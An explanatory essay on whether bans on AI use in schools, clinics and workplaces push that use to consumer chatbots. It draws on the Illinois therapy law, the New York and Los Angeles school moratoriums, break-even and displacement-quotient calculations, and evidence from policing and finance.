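# When banning an AI use in schools, workplaces and clinics moves it to consumer products

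## What does it mean for a ban to displace an AI use?

Since August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has barred licensed psychologists, counsellors and social workers from letting AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". They may use it for scheduling, billing and, on certain conditions, drafting notes. A client can still go home and describe the same problem to ChatGPT. Doing so carries no penalty, as Popular Science noted in *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* within days of when the governor signed the Act.

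Many rules restrict an AI use in one setting but leave a similar product available to anyone with a phone. New York City's public schools began the 2026–27 year with a ban on student-facing AI up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles took generative AI off its students' school devices for a year. The European Union forbids employers and schools to use AI that reads people's emotions. Many companies let staff use only company-approved tools. Anyone writing such a rule has to ask how much of the use it will end and how much it will only move to consumer products.

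An institution-bound ban forbids an AI use only in certain settings, such as schools or workplaces, or only to certain professionals, such as licensed therapists. The consumer channel consists of the AI products that people get directly, rather than through a school, employer or clinic. The best known are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are conversational products that their makers do not sell for one regulated purpose. "Channel" refers to who supplies the product, wherever it is used, so a pupil who opens ChatGPT on a private phone in class is using the consumer channel.

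That channel is very large. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites Pew Research Center surveys on chatbot use. In 2026, about half of US adults used chatbots, and a quarter of all adults used them almost daily. In 2025, 64% of teenagers used them.

Displacement is use that appears in another channel and would not have appeared there without the ban. People who argue about these bans often leave out the second condition, which excludes use that would have appeared in the other channel anyway.

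It makes sense to call a ban institution-bound to the extent that it leaves the consumer version of the use alone. Laws are seldom purely institution-bound. The Illinois act mostly qualifies, but it also forbids companies to offer AI therapy to the public, so it affects some consumer apps as well as therapists. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the university's public affairs institute in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke* that the act stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist while patients "can still turn to tools like ChatGPT". A Colorado law that took effect on August 12, 2026 fits the definition more closely, because its limits fall on regulated psychotherapy professionals, according to Digital Health Insights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026). Nevada, by contrast, put AI providers, clinicians and public schools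 under one statute.

### Why the rules stop at the institution

Bans target institutions partly because legislators and managers have powers there that they lack elsewhere. A state licenses therapists, so it can fine or discipline them. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on the district's own devices and networks in January 2023. The Los Angeles moratorium of September 2026 likewise applies to district devices, for an estimated 378,000 students. Neither district has any say over a family's own laptop at home. Employers are similarly limited, mostly to employment contracts, the computers they issue and their agreements with software suppliers.

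In the United States, the division of powers tends to have the same effect. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, points out that states have historically governed clinical practice through licensing boards, while the federal government has handled medical devices and health data standards. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. A state legislator who hears alarming stories about AI therapy can therefore most easily regulate licensed therapists, even when the stories are about consumer apps. That seems to have happened in Illinois. Bob Morgan, who wrote the bill, told Marketplace in *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) that social workers had told him about therapy bots giving dangerous advice. Much of the resulting act covers what licensed professionals may do.

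Pupils, patients and employees also cannot easily refuse an AI use. EU lawmakers gave this as their ground for the emotion-recognition ban. The preamble to the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, cites "the imbalance of power in the context of work or education". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* treats that imbalance as the main reason the ban covers only those two settings. Horiuchi (2026), discussing UNESCO's guidance on neurotechnology in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, argues that a right to refuse has little value when refusing brings a substantial disadvantage or when no equivalent alternative exists. An employee who objects to software that scores mood from facial movements, for example, may have to give up the job. Patients may not know what there is to refuse. Aldhalimi notes that even clinicians may not know which AI tools are in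 the record system their hospital chose.

Whether these concerns still apply after a use moves to consumer products depends on the reason for the ban. A worker who tries a mood-tracking app at home out of curiosity doesn't face the harm EU lawmakers wanted to prevent, since nobody forced the worker to use it. A client who takes a crisis to an untested chatbot may still face the harm Illinois legislators wanted to prevent, because they were worried about bad advice, which is no better when the client chooses the chatbot freely.

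American legislators are also somewhat reluctant to police private conversation, partly for legal reasons. The Illinois act includes "respecting individual choice" in its stated purpose. JCOTS reports an unresolved debate over whether the First Amendment, which protects a right to listen as well as to speak, limits a state's power to regulate the content of chatbot conversations. A rule on what a licensed professional does at work seems legally safer than one on what an adult may ask a chatbot in private, though courts have yet to test most of this.

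### Three ways for a use to move

- The same person switches to a consumer product: a client whose therapist withdraws an AI tool that talked her through exercises between sessions asks ChatGPT to do it instead.
- Staff do the institution's work on personal accounts: a clinic blocks AI note-taking, and a counsellor pastes session notes into a private chatbot account in the evening.
- A company relabels or redirects its product: an app that its maker advertised as a counsellor becomes a self-care chatbot and stays on the same phones.

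These cases differ in who makes the decision and who bears the risk. The client who switches mostly takes the risk on herself, while the counsellor with the private account puts clients at risk who have not agreed to it and will probably never hear of it. The counsellor's behaviour is usually called shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use for work without their employer's approval, often through personal accounts. Many psychologists already use AI in their work. Aldhalimi cites a survey by the American Psychological Association in which 56% of 1,742 psychologists had used AI to assist their practice at least once in the previous year. The survey figure does not show how many would carry on privately if a clinic told them to stop.

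Relabelling is unusual in that the user need not do anything. It is a kind of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging or describing a product so that it falls under lighter rules while doing much the same thing. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reported that the makers of Earkick, a mental health app, had changed their website's description of its chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" in late September 2025, some weeks after the Illinois act. The timing suggests a link, but the company had gone back and forth over the word "therapist" before, partly to improve its search visibility, so the act may not explain the whole change.

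Gerke expected the Illinois act to push some companies to work with licensed professionals instead of selling to the public. If that happened on any scale, the ban would move some use from consumer products to institutions, the opposite of what critics usually predict.

### What displacement is not

The most common mistake is to count consumer use that was growing anyway as displacement. Many people were already going to chatbots for comfort and advice when Illinois passed its ban. Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, describe consumers as already using freely available models for self-guided "therapy", and JCOTS cites research that ranks therapy and companionship as the fastest-growing use of chatbots. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace that bans like the Illinois one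 do not address people who turn to ChatGPT or Character.AI, a service built around chatbot characters, for support. Wright is right that the bans leave these people out, but that doesn't show that the bans displaced them, because most of them may never have had a therapist who used AI.

Because the chatbot market is growing so fast, a before-and-after count in a single place can't show how many people a ban moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 therapy clients in a state with a ban asked a chatbot for emotional support before the ban, and 30 did a year later. If the figure rose from 20 to 28 over the same year in similar states without a ban, the best estimate is that the ban moved 2 clients per 100 and the other 8 would have started using chatbots anyway. Without the comparison states, we couldn't tell whether the ban had moved 2 clients per 100 or all 10.

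A use is displaced when someone in the same town gets the same help through a different channel, so a supplier's move to another country is not displacement. Moving may not get the supplier around a ban either. The EU prohibition covers both placing an emotion-recognition system on the market and using it, so a developer that leaves Berlin still cannot sell the system to a Berlin employer for monitoring staff. A supplier's withdrawal can cause displacement, but is not enough to establish it. Shastri reported that the AI therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois. Whether the use moved depends on what those users did next. Some may have opened ChatGPT, some may have found a therapist, and some may have done neither.

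Then there is plain disobedience. A therapist who goes on letting the clinic's own chatbot talk with clients has broken the rule without moving anything, and the remedy is enforcement. The border with shadow AI is thin, admittedly, since the counsellor with the private account is disobeying too. The difference lies in the product. Once the work runs through an account that the clinic neither supplies nor sees, the clinic's logs, contracts and privacy settings no longer apply to it, and stricter checks on the clinic's own system will find nothing. A pupil who uses a chatbot on a family computer, by contrast, may be breaking no rule at all, because a ban on school devices does not extend to that computer. (The teacher may still have forbidden AI help with the homework, which is a separate rule.)

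### "Unregulated" is usually too strong

By late 2026, "unregulated" is a poor description of the consumer products people turn to when an AI use is banned only within institutions, though it was roughly accurate a few years ago. Critics of such bans tend to use the word. Ash's message to blocked users complained of "unregulated chatbots" that the Illinois law had left free to cause harm, and Aldhalimi uses the same word for the chatbots that patients can find outside the clinic.

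General consumer protection law applies to chatbots as it does to other products. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Professional licensing rules can also apply to consumer chatbots. Texas and Pennsylvania pursued chatbot companies under decades-old consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules, without passing an AI law (Quartz, 2026). In the Pennsylvania case, JCOTS reports, the state's Board of Medicine sued the company behind Character.AI over a chatbot named "Emilie" that had presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry.

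*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* recounts *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a US federal district court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in product liability claims for defective design, whatever disclaimers its terms of service contain. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal court reviewed the point, so other courts may follow the ruling but are not bound by it. Privacy protections are the weakest. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law for the sensitive things people type into a chatbot, though some states have partial protections. Utah, for example, bars the sale of identifiable health data from mental health chatbots.

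The newest laws regulate chatbots themselves. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York has since banned companion chatbots from using a list of features with anyone under 18, starting January 1, 2027.

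It is unclear whether these laws cover ChatGPT or only apps that sell companionship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a commentary on California's second chatbot statute, think the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on what a system can do and not on how its maker markets it. JCOTS is more doubtful about laws on the Californian model and relays a concern that their long lists of exemptions may exclude mainstream providers. The capability-based wording supports Eichen and Leong's reading, but only enforcement will settle the question. The second California statute excludes employers that offer a chatbot to their own personnel and colleges that offer one solely for education, so in this respect a consumer product can face stricter rules than the institution's own tool.

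Consumer products mainly lack anyone who checks the advice beforehand or could lose a licence over it. Gerke notes that the Food and Drug Administration does not review chatbots that companies market as "wellness" products. The newer laws focus on disclosure, crises and children, so they give fairly little protection to an adult with an ordinary bout of depression. Illinois is not among the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues list. An Illinois client who goes home from therapy and opens ChatGPT has the protection of general consumer law, a possible claim for damages afterwards, and whatever safeguards OpenAI has chosen to build in.

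## When does displacement defeat the purpose of a ban?

If clients are less protected using ChatGPT at home than using a chatbot supervised by a therapist, banning the supervised chatbot could do harm even if most clients who lose it never replace it. The outcome depends on how much of the use moves to consumer products and how much more harm it does there.

Suppose a ban cuts use inside the institution by N. The displacement rate, d, is the rise in outside use that the ban causes, divided by that fall, so outside use rises by dN. Net harm means harm minus benefit. Total harm then changes as follows:

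change in total harm = (dN × net harm per outside use) − (N × net harm per inside use)

When both inside and outside uses do net harm, a ban reduces total harm only if the displacement rate d is smaller than the harm of an inside use divided by the harm of an outside use. At that ratio, called the break-even rate, the harm added outside equals the harm removed inside. N cancels out, so the size of the ban affects how much total harm changes but not whether it rises or falls.

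In an invented example, a ban stops 1,000 chatbot conversations a month inside clinics. Each conversation does one unit of harm in a clinic and two on a consumer product. The break-even rate is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, so the ban increases total harm if more than 500 of those conversations move to consumer products each month.

| Displacement rate | Harm removed inside | Harm added outside | Change in total harm |
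|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 1,400 | +400 |
| −0.1 | 1,000 | −200 | −1,200 |

At a rate of 0.7 the ban has backfired, but an official who counted only conversations would report a success because 300 of the 1,000 have stopped for good. The negative rate in the last row shows diffusion of benefits, where the ban in clinics also lowers use outside them, perhaps because clients conclude that the whole practice is unwise.

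People who agree on the displacement rate can still disagree about the ban because they disagree about how harmful outside use is compared with inside use. If the two are equally harmful, the break-even rate is 1, and the ban fails only if it creates more outside use than the inside use it stops. If outside use is ten times as harmful, the ban fails once more than a tenth of the inside use moves outside.

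The harm figures are averages over the uses that stop and the uses that appear, and these may be unlike the typical use. Casual users probably give up AI first. If the clients who turn to ChatGPT are mainly those in crisis, the relevant outside harm is the harm from a crisis conversation, which could be far above the average for consumer chatbots. The formula also leaves out the cost of enforcement and treats harms to different people as interchangeable, so a risk that a counsellor imposes on clients counts the same as one that a client takes knowingly.

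### When a use does more good than harm

The break-even test assumes that use is harmful on both sides of the line. Often that is the very thing in dispute.

Suppose a supervised tool helps clients practise exercises between sessions, while the consumer substitute does harm. A ban then does net harm at any displacement rate of zero or above, because it removes a benefit and every client who switches adds harm. It could do net good only if it also reduced outside use substantially, an effect called diffusion of benefits. For example, if each inside use does one unit of good and each outside use does two units of harm, outside use would have to fall by more than one for every two inside uses that the ban stops.

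Displacement is welcome when the consumer product is better for people than the banned tool. A school's chatbot might hand pupils finished answers, while the tutoring app that some parents would use instead makes them work through the problem. Every pupil who switches to the app is then better off, so a high displacement rate counts in favour of the ban.

If the supervised use and the outside use both do good, a ban helps only when the outside product is better and enough people move to it. If the outside product is twice as good, more than half would have to switch. There seems to be little reason to choose a ban for this purpose when a recommendation might do. Some disputes that appear to be about displacement may really be about whether the supervised use was harmful.

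### The boundary problem in finance

Bank regulators have long had to deal with activity that moves outside their rules. An effective rule stops banks from doing something profitable, which lowers their returns relative to those of firms just outside the rule. *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) describes how business then flows from the regulated side to the unregulated one. Banks may also set up their own lightly regulated affiliates, which are part of what people call shadow banking.

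Some of this movement is a sign that the rule has had an effect. *The Boundary Problem* became the basis for an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report on reforming bank rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The paper advises supervisors that a rule may be ineffective if banks are not trying to avoid it. Similarly, if a district bans its school chatbot and home use does not change, pupils may have given up the habit, or few of them may have used the school's chatbot in the first place.

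Two British episodes in the appendix show why the harm an activity does after it moves matters more than the move itself. British regulators were relieved when foreign banks rather than British ones financed Canary Wharf, a huge office project in London. Their job was to keep British banks from overstretching themselves, and they were not responsible for risky loans by foreign banks. In the early 1970s, by contrast, constraints on the main British banks, only some of them regulatory, left much property lending to "fringe banks" outside the controls. The property market collapsed in autumn 1973 and brought down the fringe banks. The Bank of England had to organise a rescue, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended regulation to all banks.

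British regulators were responsible for almost none of the harm from the Canary Wharf loans, so displacement did not hurt them. But they did have to deal with the harm from the fringe loans. Many AI bans look more like the fringe loans. A school that blocks chatbots still has to teach the pupil who used one at home, and a therapist still has to treat the client who took bad advice from one.

The appendix suggests drawing a ban's boundary where people are unlikely to switch from one side to the other. That is hard when the same company's model can run both the school's tool and an app on the pupil's phone.

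### How to measure what moved

Criminologists have a similar problem, because critics of local police operations often say that crime just moves round the corner. In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a simple measure, the weighted displacement quotient. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied it to crime around rebuilt estates in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. It needs crime counts from a target area (A), a surrounding area to which crime might move (B) and a comparison area (C), before the operation (0) and after it (1):

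WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The denominator measures how the target area did relative to the comparison area, and the numerator does the same for the surroundings. When the operation has cut crime in the target area, a positive score means that crime also fell nearby (diffusion of benefits). A score between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved, but less than the operation prevented. A score below −1 means that crime rose in the surroundings by more than it fell in the target area.

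Multiplying the top and bottom by C1 makes the logic easier to see:

WDQ = (B1 − B0 × C1/C0) ÷ (A1 − A0 × C1/C0)

Each bracket is now the actual count minus the count expected if the area had followed the comparison area's trend. If that expectation is right, the quotient is the displacement rate with its sign reversed. The cut-off of −1 assumes that a burglary is equally bad on either street. For an AI use that is twice as harmful outside the institution that bans it, the cut-off would be −0.5.

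In another example with invented numbers, pupils in a district use AI for 1,000 hours a week at school and 2,000 at home. After a school ban, school use falls to 400 hours and home use rises to 3,000. On the face of it, the ban seems to have backfired, because home use rose by 1,000 hours while school use fell by only 600, a displacement rate of about 1.7.

Now suppose that AI use in similar districts without a ban grew by 30% over the same months. Without its ban, the first district would probably have reached 1,300 hours at school and 2,600 at home. The ban therefore removed 900 hours at school and added 400 at home, a displacement rate of 0.44. If home use is twice as harmful, that is just under the break-even rate of 0.5. If use in the similar districts had grown by 60%, the expected figure for home use would have been 3,200 hours, and the actual 3,000 would suggest that the ban reduced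 home use. The same rise in home use, from 2,000 hours to 3,000, can therefore mean that the ban backfired, narrowly worked or reduced use at home as well as at school, depending on how much use would have grown without it.

Researchers can tell these apart only with a comparison group, which they often lack. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) collected 44 policing studies, 25 of which had no control area. A single comparison figure may not be enough, since AI use at home may be growing faster than AI use at school for reasons unrelated to any ban. It would be safer to compare home use and school use separately, each with the same kind of use elsewhere. The comparison places also have to be unaffected by the ban, which is hard to ensure when a ban in New York City makes national news and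 may prompt parents in other districts to set their own rules.

Cahill stresses that the quotient is descriptive. Bowers and Johnson designed it to detect possible displacement, not to measure its exact size. It is especially unreliable when the ban barely changed inside use, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small random change in outside use produces a very large score. For studies without random assignment, Bowers and colleagues mention the sensible precaution of looking for displacement only where there is evidence that the intervention worked.

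### What happened when police targeted particular streets

Local policing displaces less crime than its critics tend to assume. Bowers and colleagues pooled the 16 studies with adequate data and found that crime fell in the targeted areas relative to comparison areas and, on average, did not rise in the surrounding areas. Crime in the surrounding areas fell by a small but statistically significant amount under the most favourable reading of the data, and showed no clear change under the least favourable.

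A larger review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), had similar findings. It covered 65 studies of policing at high-crime spots, which included 40 tests for displacement or diffusion of benefits. The results leaned towards diffusion in 29 tests and towards displacement in 11. Only one of those 11, from a foot-patrol experiment in Philadelphia, was statistically significant, and those patrols still prevented more violent crime than they displaced.

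These averages may miss some displacement. Most of the tests covered only the blocks next to the target, and Braga and colleagues quote an old warning by the criminologists Barr and Pease that if displacement were complete, some of the displaced crime would fall outside the places and types of crime under study, or be too thinly spread to notice. The literature also has an opposite bias, because nearly all of the studies in the 2011 review reported on displacement, but about half left it unclear whether benefits had spread, mostly because the researchers had not looked.

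The result hardest for the optimists to explain comes from Bogotá, where the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found modest direct effects and signs that crime, especially property crime, had moved to neighbouring streets. According to a later abstract of the paper, the data can rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%, though homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5% across the city.

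The amount of property crime that moved is less certain than that summary suggests. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), a statistical paper that reanalysed the experiment, describes the original displacement result for property crime as only marginally significant. It also warns that standard tests may mislead when treating some streets could affect every street in a city. So the Bogotá experiment is fair evidence that a place-based policy can have little effect on total crime, but weaker evidence of where the crime went.

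In Fortaleza, Brazil, police set up 3,423 surprise roadblocks in 2012 and 2013, each lasting five to six hours. In *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, Carvalho and Guerra (2025) estimate that an average roadblock cut violent crime in its immediate area by 35%. Crime rose by 6% just after the police left, but deterrence over the following days offset the rise, and they found no movement of crime to blocks within 1.5 km. An evaluation in the first hour after a roadblock would have recorded displacement that was gone by the end of the week. An early evaluation of an AI ban could likewise overstate displacement, because pupils might try a workaround for a month and then drop it, or understate it, because they might take a month to find one.

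Carvalho and Guerra think unpredictability may have limited displacement, because drivers could not tell where the next roadblock would be. Bans by institutions are more predictable. Everyone knows, for example, that a school's filter covers only the school's devices. A pupil who opens a chatbot at home also usually breaks no law, whereas a burglar who moves to the next street still risks arrest. Both differences suggest that AI use will move more readily than crime does. The policing studies are good evidence that displacement isn't inevitable, but their estimates shouldn't be used in the formula for an AI ban.

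### What makes a use more likely to move

Theories of crime differ on displacement because they explain motive differently. As Bowers and colleagues explain, if unemployment or a criminal subculture drives people to offend, blocking one opportunity should lead them to look for another. If offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, some will decide that the next opportunity isn't worth the trouble. Blattman and colleagues suggest that each explanation may be right about different crimes, and that crimes with a sustained motive may move more easily than crimes of passion.

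AI use probably varies in the same way, although this is a prediction from these other fields rather than a measurement. A pupil with an essay due on Friday will still have a motive to use AI at home on Thursday night. A pupil who plays with the school's chatbot because the lesson is dull may find something else to do if it is banned. A client on a waiting list who has nobody to talk to will have the same need after a ban.

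More of the banned use moves to consumer products when they are close substitutes and easy to switch to. For essay help, a consumer chatbot is nearly the same as a school's version, and sometimes better because it has fewer restrictions. Switching is also easy, since many people would only have to open an app they already have. A specialised tool that reads a patient's hospital record is much harder to replace at home.

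Other uses depend on the institution's prompting. Pupils use some tools because a teacher set an exercise in them, and clinicians use some because a button appears in the record system. If a ban removes the assignment or the button, much of that use should stop, because the user never went looking for the tool. Habitual use often stops too when the routine is tied to a particular place, such as drafting every report in the tool that opens with the office computer. But someone who has learned at work to draft everything with AI may miss it enough to open a private account.

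A ban might also discourage uses it doesn't cover. Criminologists explain diffusion of benefits partly by offenders' uncertainty about how far a crackdown extends, and partly by discouragement, when a crime no longer seems worth the effort. Uncertainty about punishment can explain little where outside use is legal. But a licensing board's decision that AI should not conduct therapy might persuade some clients that it is a bad idea anywhere, and a school ban might give parents a reason to set a rule at home.

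As a first guess, a banned use is more likely to move to consumer products when the users themselves wanted it. A good part of students' use of AI for essay help will probably move, for example. Very little use of software that scores employees' moods probably will, because the employer wanted it and few employees would use it on themselves.

### "People will do it anyway"

The most common objection to a ban that applies only within institutions is that people will do it anyway, so the ban is pointless. The economist Albert Hirschman spent years on objections of this kind, beginning with *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture on the claim that reforms backfire. He followed it with a book, and later, looking back on that book in The American Prospect, he listed three stock arguments against reform: futility, the claim that a reform will change nothing; perversity, the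 claim that it will produce the opposite of what its supporters want; and jeopardy, the claim that it will endanger some earlier achievement. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) points out that people on both the left and the right use these arguments.

A ban is futile if displacement is at about the break-even rate and perverse if displacement is above it. The same ban can't be both, yet critics move easily from saying that people will do it anyway to saying that they will do it somewhere worse. If nearly everyone moves and the new place is much worse, the ban is damaging, which takes more evidence to establish than futility does.

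A review in The New York Review of Books credits Hirschman with showing that the three objections are mechanical, exaggerated and "often wrong". But some bans are futile, so recognising a futility argument doesn't refute it. Each of its premises has to be checked.

The critic's argument starts from the claim that people who lose an AI use at school, at work or in a clinic will turn to consumer products. Some will, but the argument holds only if the displacement rate is at or above break-even, and the policing studies show that it is unsafe to assume this. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI regulation in general often "displaces rather than eliminates harm" and pushes risk into places where monitoring is weaker. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements, and without a rate we can't tell whether a ban displaces a little use or enough to defeat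 its purpose.

Critics' next premise, often unstated, is that the use is at least as harmful after it moves. This is quite likely for therapy chatbots, because consumer products do little to protect an adult in distress. It is less obvious for homework. A pupil who uses a chatbot at home may learn as little as one who uses it in class, but not obviously less. If the harm is the same in both places, the ban fails only if the displacement rate reaches 1.

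Even if both premises hold, they don't show that the use should be left unbanned, because a legislator has other options. The legislator could extend the rule to consumer products, as Parliament did with the fringe banks. Another option is to keep the ban and make the consumer product safer, which lowers the harm of each outside use and so raises the break-even rate. A third is to permit a supervised version that people would choose over the consumer one. Each option has drawbacks, and sometimes having no ban will be best, but the critic has to compare them. Near the end of *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman advises assessing the risks of both acting and not acting, since nobody can know either with certainty.

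The last premise is that the ban exists to reduce total use, or the total harm from it. Some bans, such as the EU's on emotion recognition, aim instead to stop institutions from imposing a use on people who cannot easily refuse. Suppose an employer stops using software to score the moods of 500 employees, and 100 of them choose to try a mood-tracking app at home. The displacement rate is 0.2, but there is no break-even rate to exceed, because nobody is making them use the app. The ban would still have achieved its purpose if all 500 had downloaded it. British regulators reasoned in much the same way when they watched foreign banks finance Canary Wharf. They wanted to protect particular institutions and did not mind if the business went ahead elsewhere.

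This reply is strong, but it mainly supports bans that protect people from being compelled to use AI. It does little to defend the Illinois therapy law, because a client can get bad advice from AI they chose to use. It supports school bans only in part, because a ban on student-facing AI affects both pupils whose teachers require them to use a chatbot and pupils who choose to use one to avoid writing an essay.

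People can also be pressured into using the consumer product. An employer banned from running mood-scoring software could invite staff to install a wellness app on their own phones and share the results with their manager. An employee worried about a promotion is hardly freer to refuse the app than the original system. An evaluator of a ban on compelled use should therefore count only the outside uses that people feel unable to decline.

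## Do school bans move AI use to the home?

American teenagers whose schools ban AI seem to use it for schoolwork about as often as teenagers whose schools allow it, so school bans may do little to reduce total use. Much of that use probably happened at home before the bans, so the similar rates don't show that bans move it there. The largest bans so far, in New York City and Los Angeles, began only in September 2026.

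### New York's two bans

New York's block on ChatGPT in January 2023 came a few weeks after a similar one in Los Angeles. Vice reported that schools could request access for teaching about AI, and Chalkbeat noted that pupils could still open ChatGPT on other devices and connections. The education department reversed the block in May 2023. By October it was planning a policy lab to guide its use of AI, according to *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023).

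In March 2026 the district proposed a traffic-light system for AI. Mills Rodrigo writes that it put almost all student use in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district shelved it. On September 2, eight days before classes began, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI, meaning AI that pupils themselves use to produce text, images or other content. It covers pupils from the city's programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) reports that the moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the school system.

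High-school students may use AI only in certain courses. They must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and what can go wrong with it, and some career courses may use AI tools under a teacher's supervision. The city also approved five pilots, for at most 50,000 students (roughly one in six high-school students) and five classes per school. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives the time for two tools in the pilots as 15 minutes a week for Quill, which coaches students in reading and writing, and 20 minutes for Edia, a maths tool that students may use in class but not for homework. *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) reports that the pilots had not started by October 8.

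Los Angeles announced its own ban hours after New York did. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that pupils aged 13 and over could previously use approved AI tools after completing a lesson on digital citizenship. The ban covers every grade.

### What the rules reach

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| New York, January to May 2023 | ChatGPT on department devices and networks | Private devices on private connections |
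| New York, 2026–27 | Student-facing generative AI through eighth grade and in most high-school classes; companion chatbots in every grade | Private use at home; lesson planning by staff; assistive technology for pupils with disabilities |
| Los Angeles, 2026–27 | Generative AI on district laptops and tablets, and on private devices signed in to a district profile | Private devices otherwise, including for homework |

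The Los Angeles school district enforces its ban with Lightspeed, web-filtering software that blocks any site or app it classes as an AI tool. The filter also applies when a pupil signs in to a district profile on a family laptop. Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that signing out removes the filter, and that the district has no mechanism or policy to stop pupils from doing schoolwork with AI on their own devices.

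New York's rule covers classroom programs as well as chatbots. Officials said they would discontinue 38 programs or switch off their AI features. Hidalgo (2026) reports in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that the city has also blocked ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade. New York's written rules on homework are stricter than Los Angeles's. Education officials consider it plagiarism for students to pass off AI work as their own, with penalties up to suspension. However, teachers told Gould (2026) that such cheating is widespread and hard to prove (*NYC students face AI ban in new school year*).

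Neither city can remove AI from school completely. Samuels acknowledged that schools may have more AI tools than the 38 on the list, because companies keep adding features to existing products. Google now puts an AI summary above its search results, and Los Angeles has told pupils not to interact with it. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) quotes Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, who doubts that a district can switch off generative AI for whole schools. Some of the AI use that appears to have moved home may therefore still be happening in the classroom.

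Nobody has measured it yet, but New York's ban will probably move less AI use to the home in the lower grades, where teachers choose the exercises, than in middle school, where pupils have essays to write.

### Do pupils under a ban use less AI?

The most direct comparison comes from the Understanding America Study, a national survey panel at the University of Southern California. In November 2025 it surveyed 348 teenagers, about a third of whom said their school banned AI altogether. *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*, published in psychoftech, reports that two-thirds of the teenagers used AI for schoolwork and 26% did so several times a week or daily. Teenagers at schools with bans used it just as much as those at schools without them.

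Pupils also used AI for similar purposes under both kinds of policy. Those under a ban were less likely to use it to search for information, edit their own writing or just see what it could do, and more likely to use it to solve problems, do creative work or talk about a personal issue. Having AI write homework, the use that schools worry about most, was equally common in both groups.

The researchers conclude that schools can't simply ban AI and expect pupils not to use it. Their data support that but don't show that bans have no effect. Only about 116 of the teenagers reported a ban. If two-thirds of those with a ban and two-thirds of those without one used AI, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a reduction from 70% to 62%. Schools may also have banned AI because their pupils used it heavily, in which case equal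 use today could hide a real reduction. The researchers also relied on teenagers to describe their school's policy, even though over half of the sample said that different teachers had different rules.

Even if total use is the same, we can't calculate the displacement rate from the survey, because it didn't separate use at school from use at home. The bans may have stopped a lot of use in class, all of which moved home, and the rate would then be 1. Or pupils may have always used AI for homework on their own phones, so the bans stopped almost no use that could move home. The second explanation seems at least as likely for homework, because pupils do most of it outside school.

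A newer survey bears more directly on switching. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* reports that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork. Goryachev, writing about the same survey, reports that 59% of those who ran into a school block finished the work on a personal device. If each block had stopped one school use and each switch had added one home use, the displacement rate would be 0.59. That rate is above break-even if home use is twice as harmful as school use, but well below it if the two are equally harmful.

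The true rate of displacement could be quite different. Some of the 59% would have turned to their phones that evening even without the block, which makes the figure too high. It also leaves out pupils who stopped trying to use AI at school once they heard about the ban. On the other hand, a pupil who gets used to an unrestricted chatbot at home may come to use it far more than the school's version.

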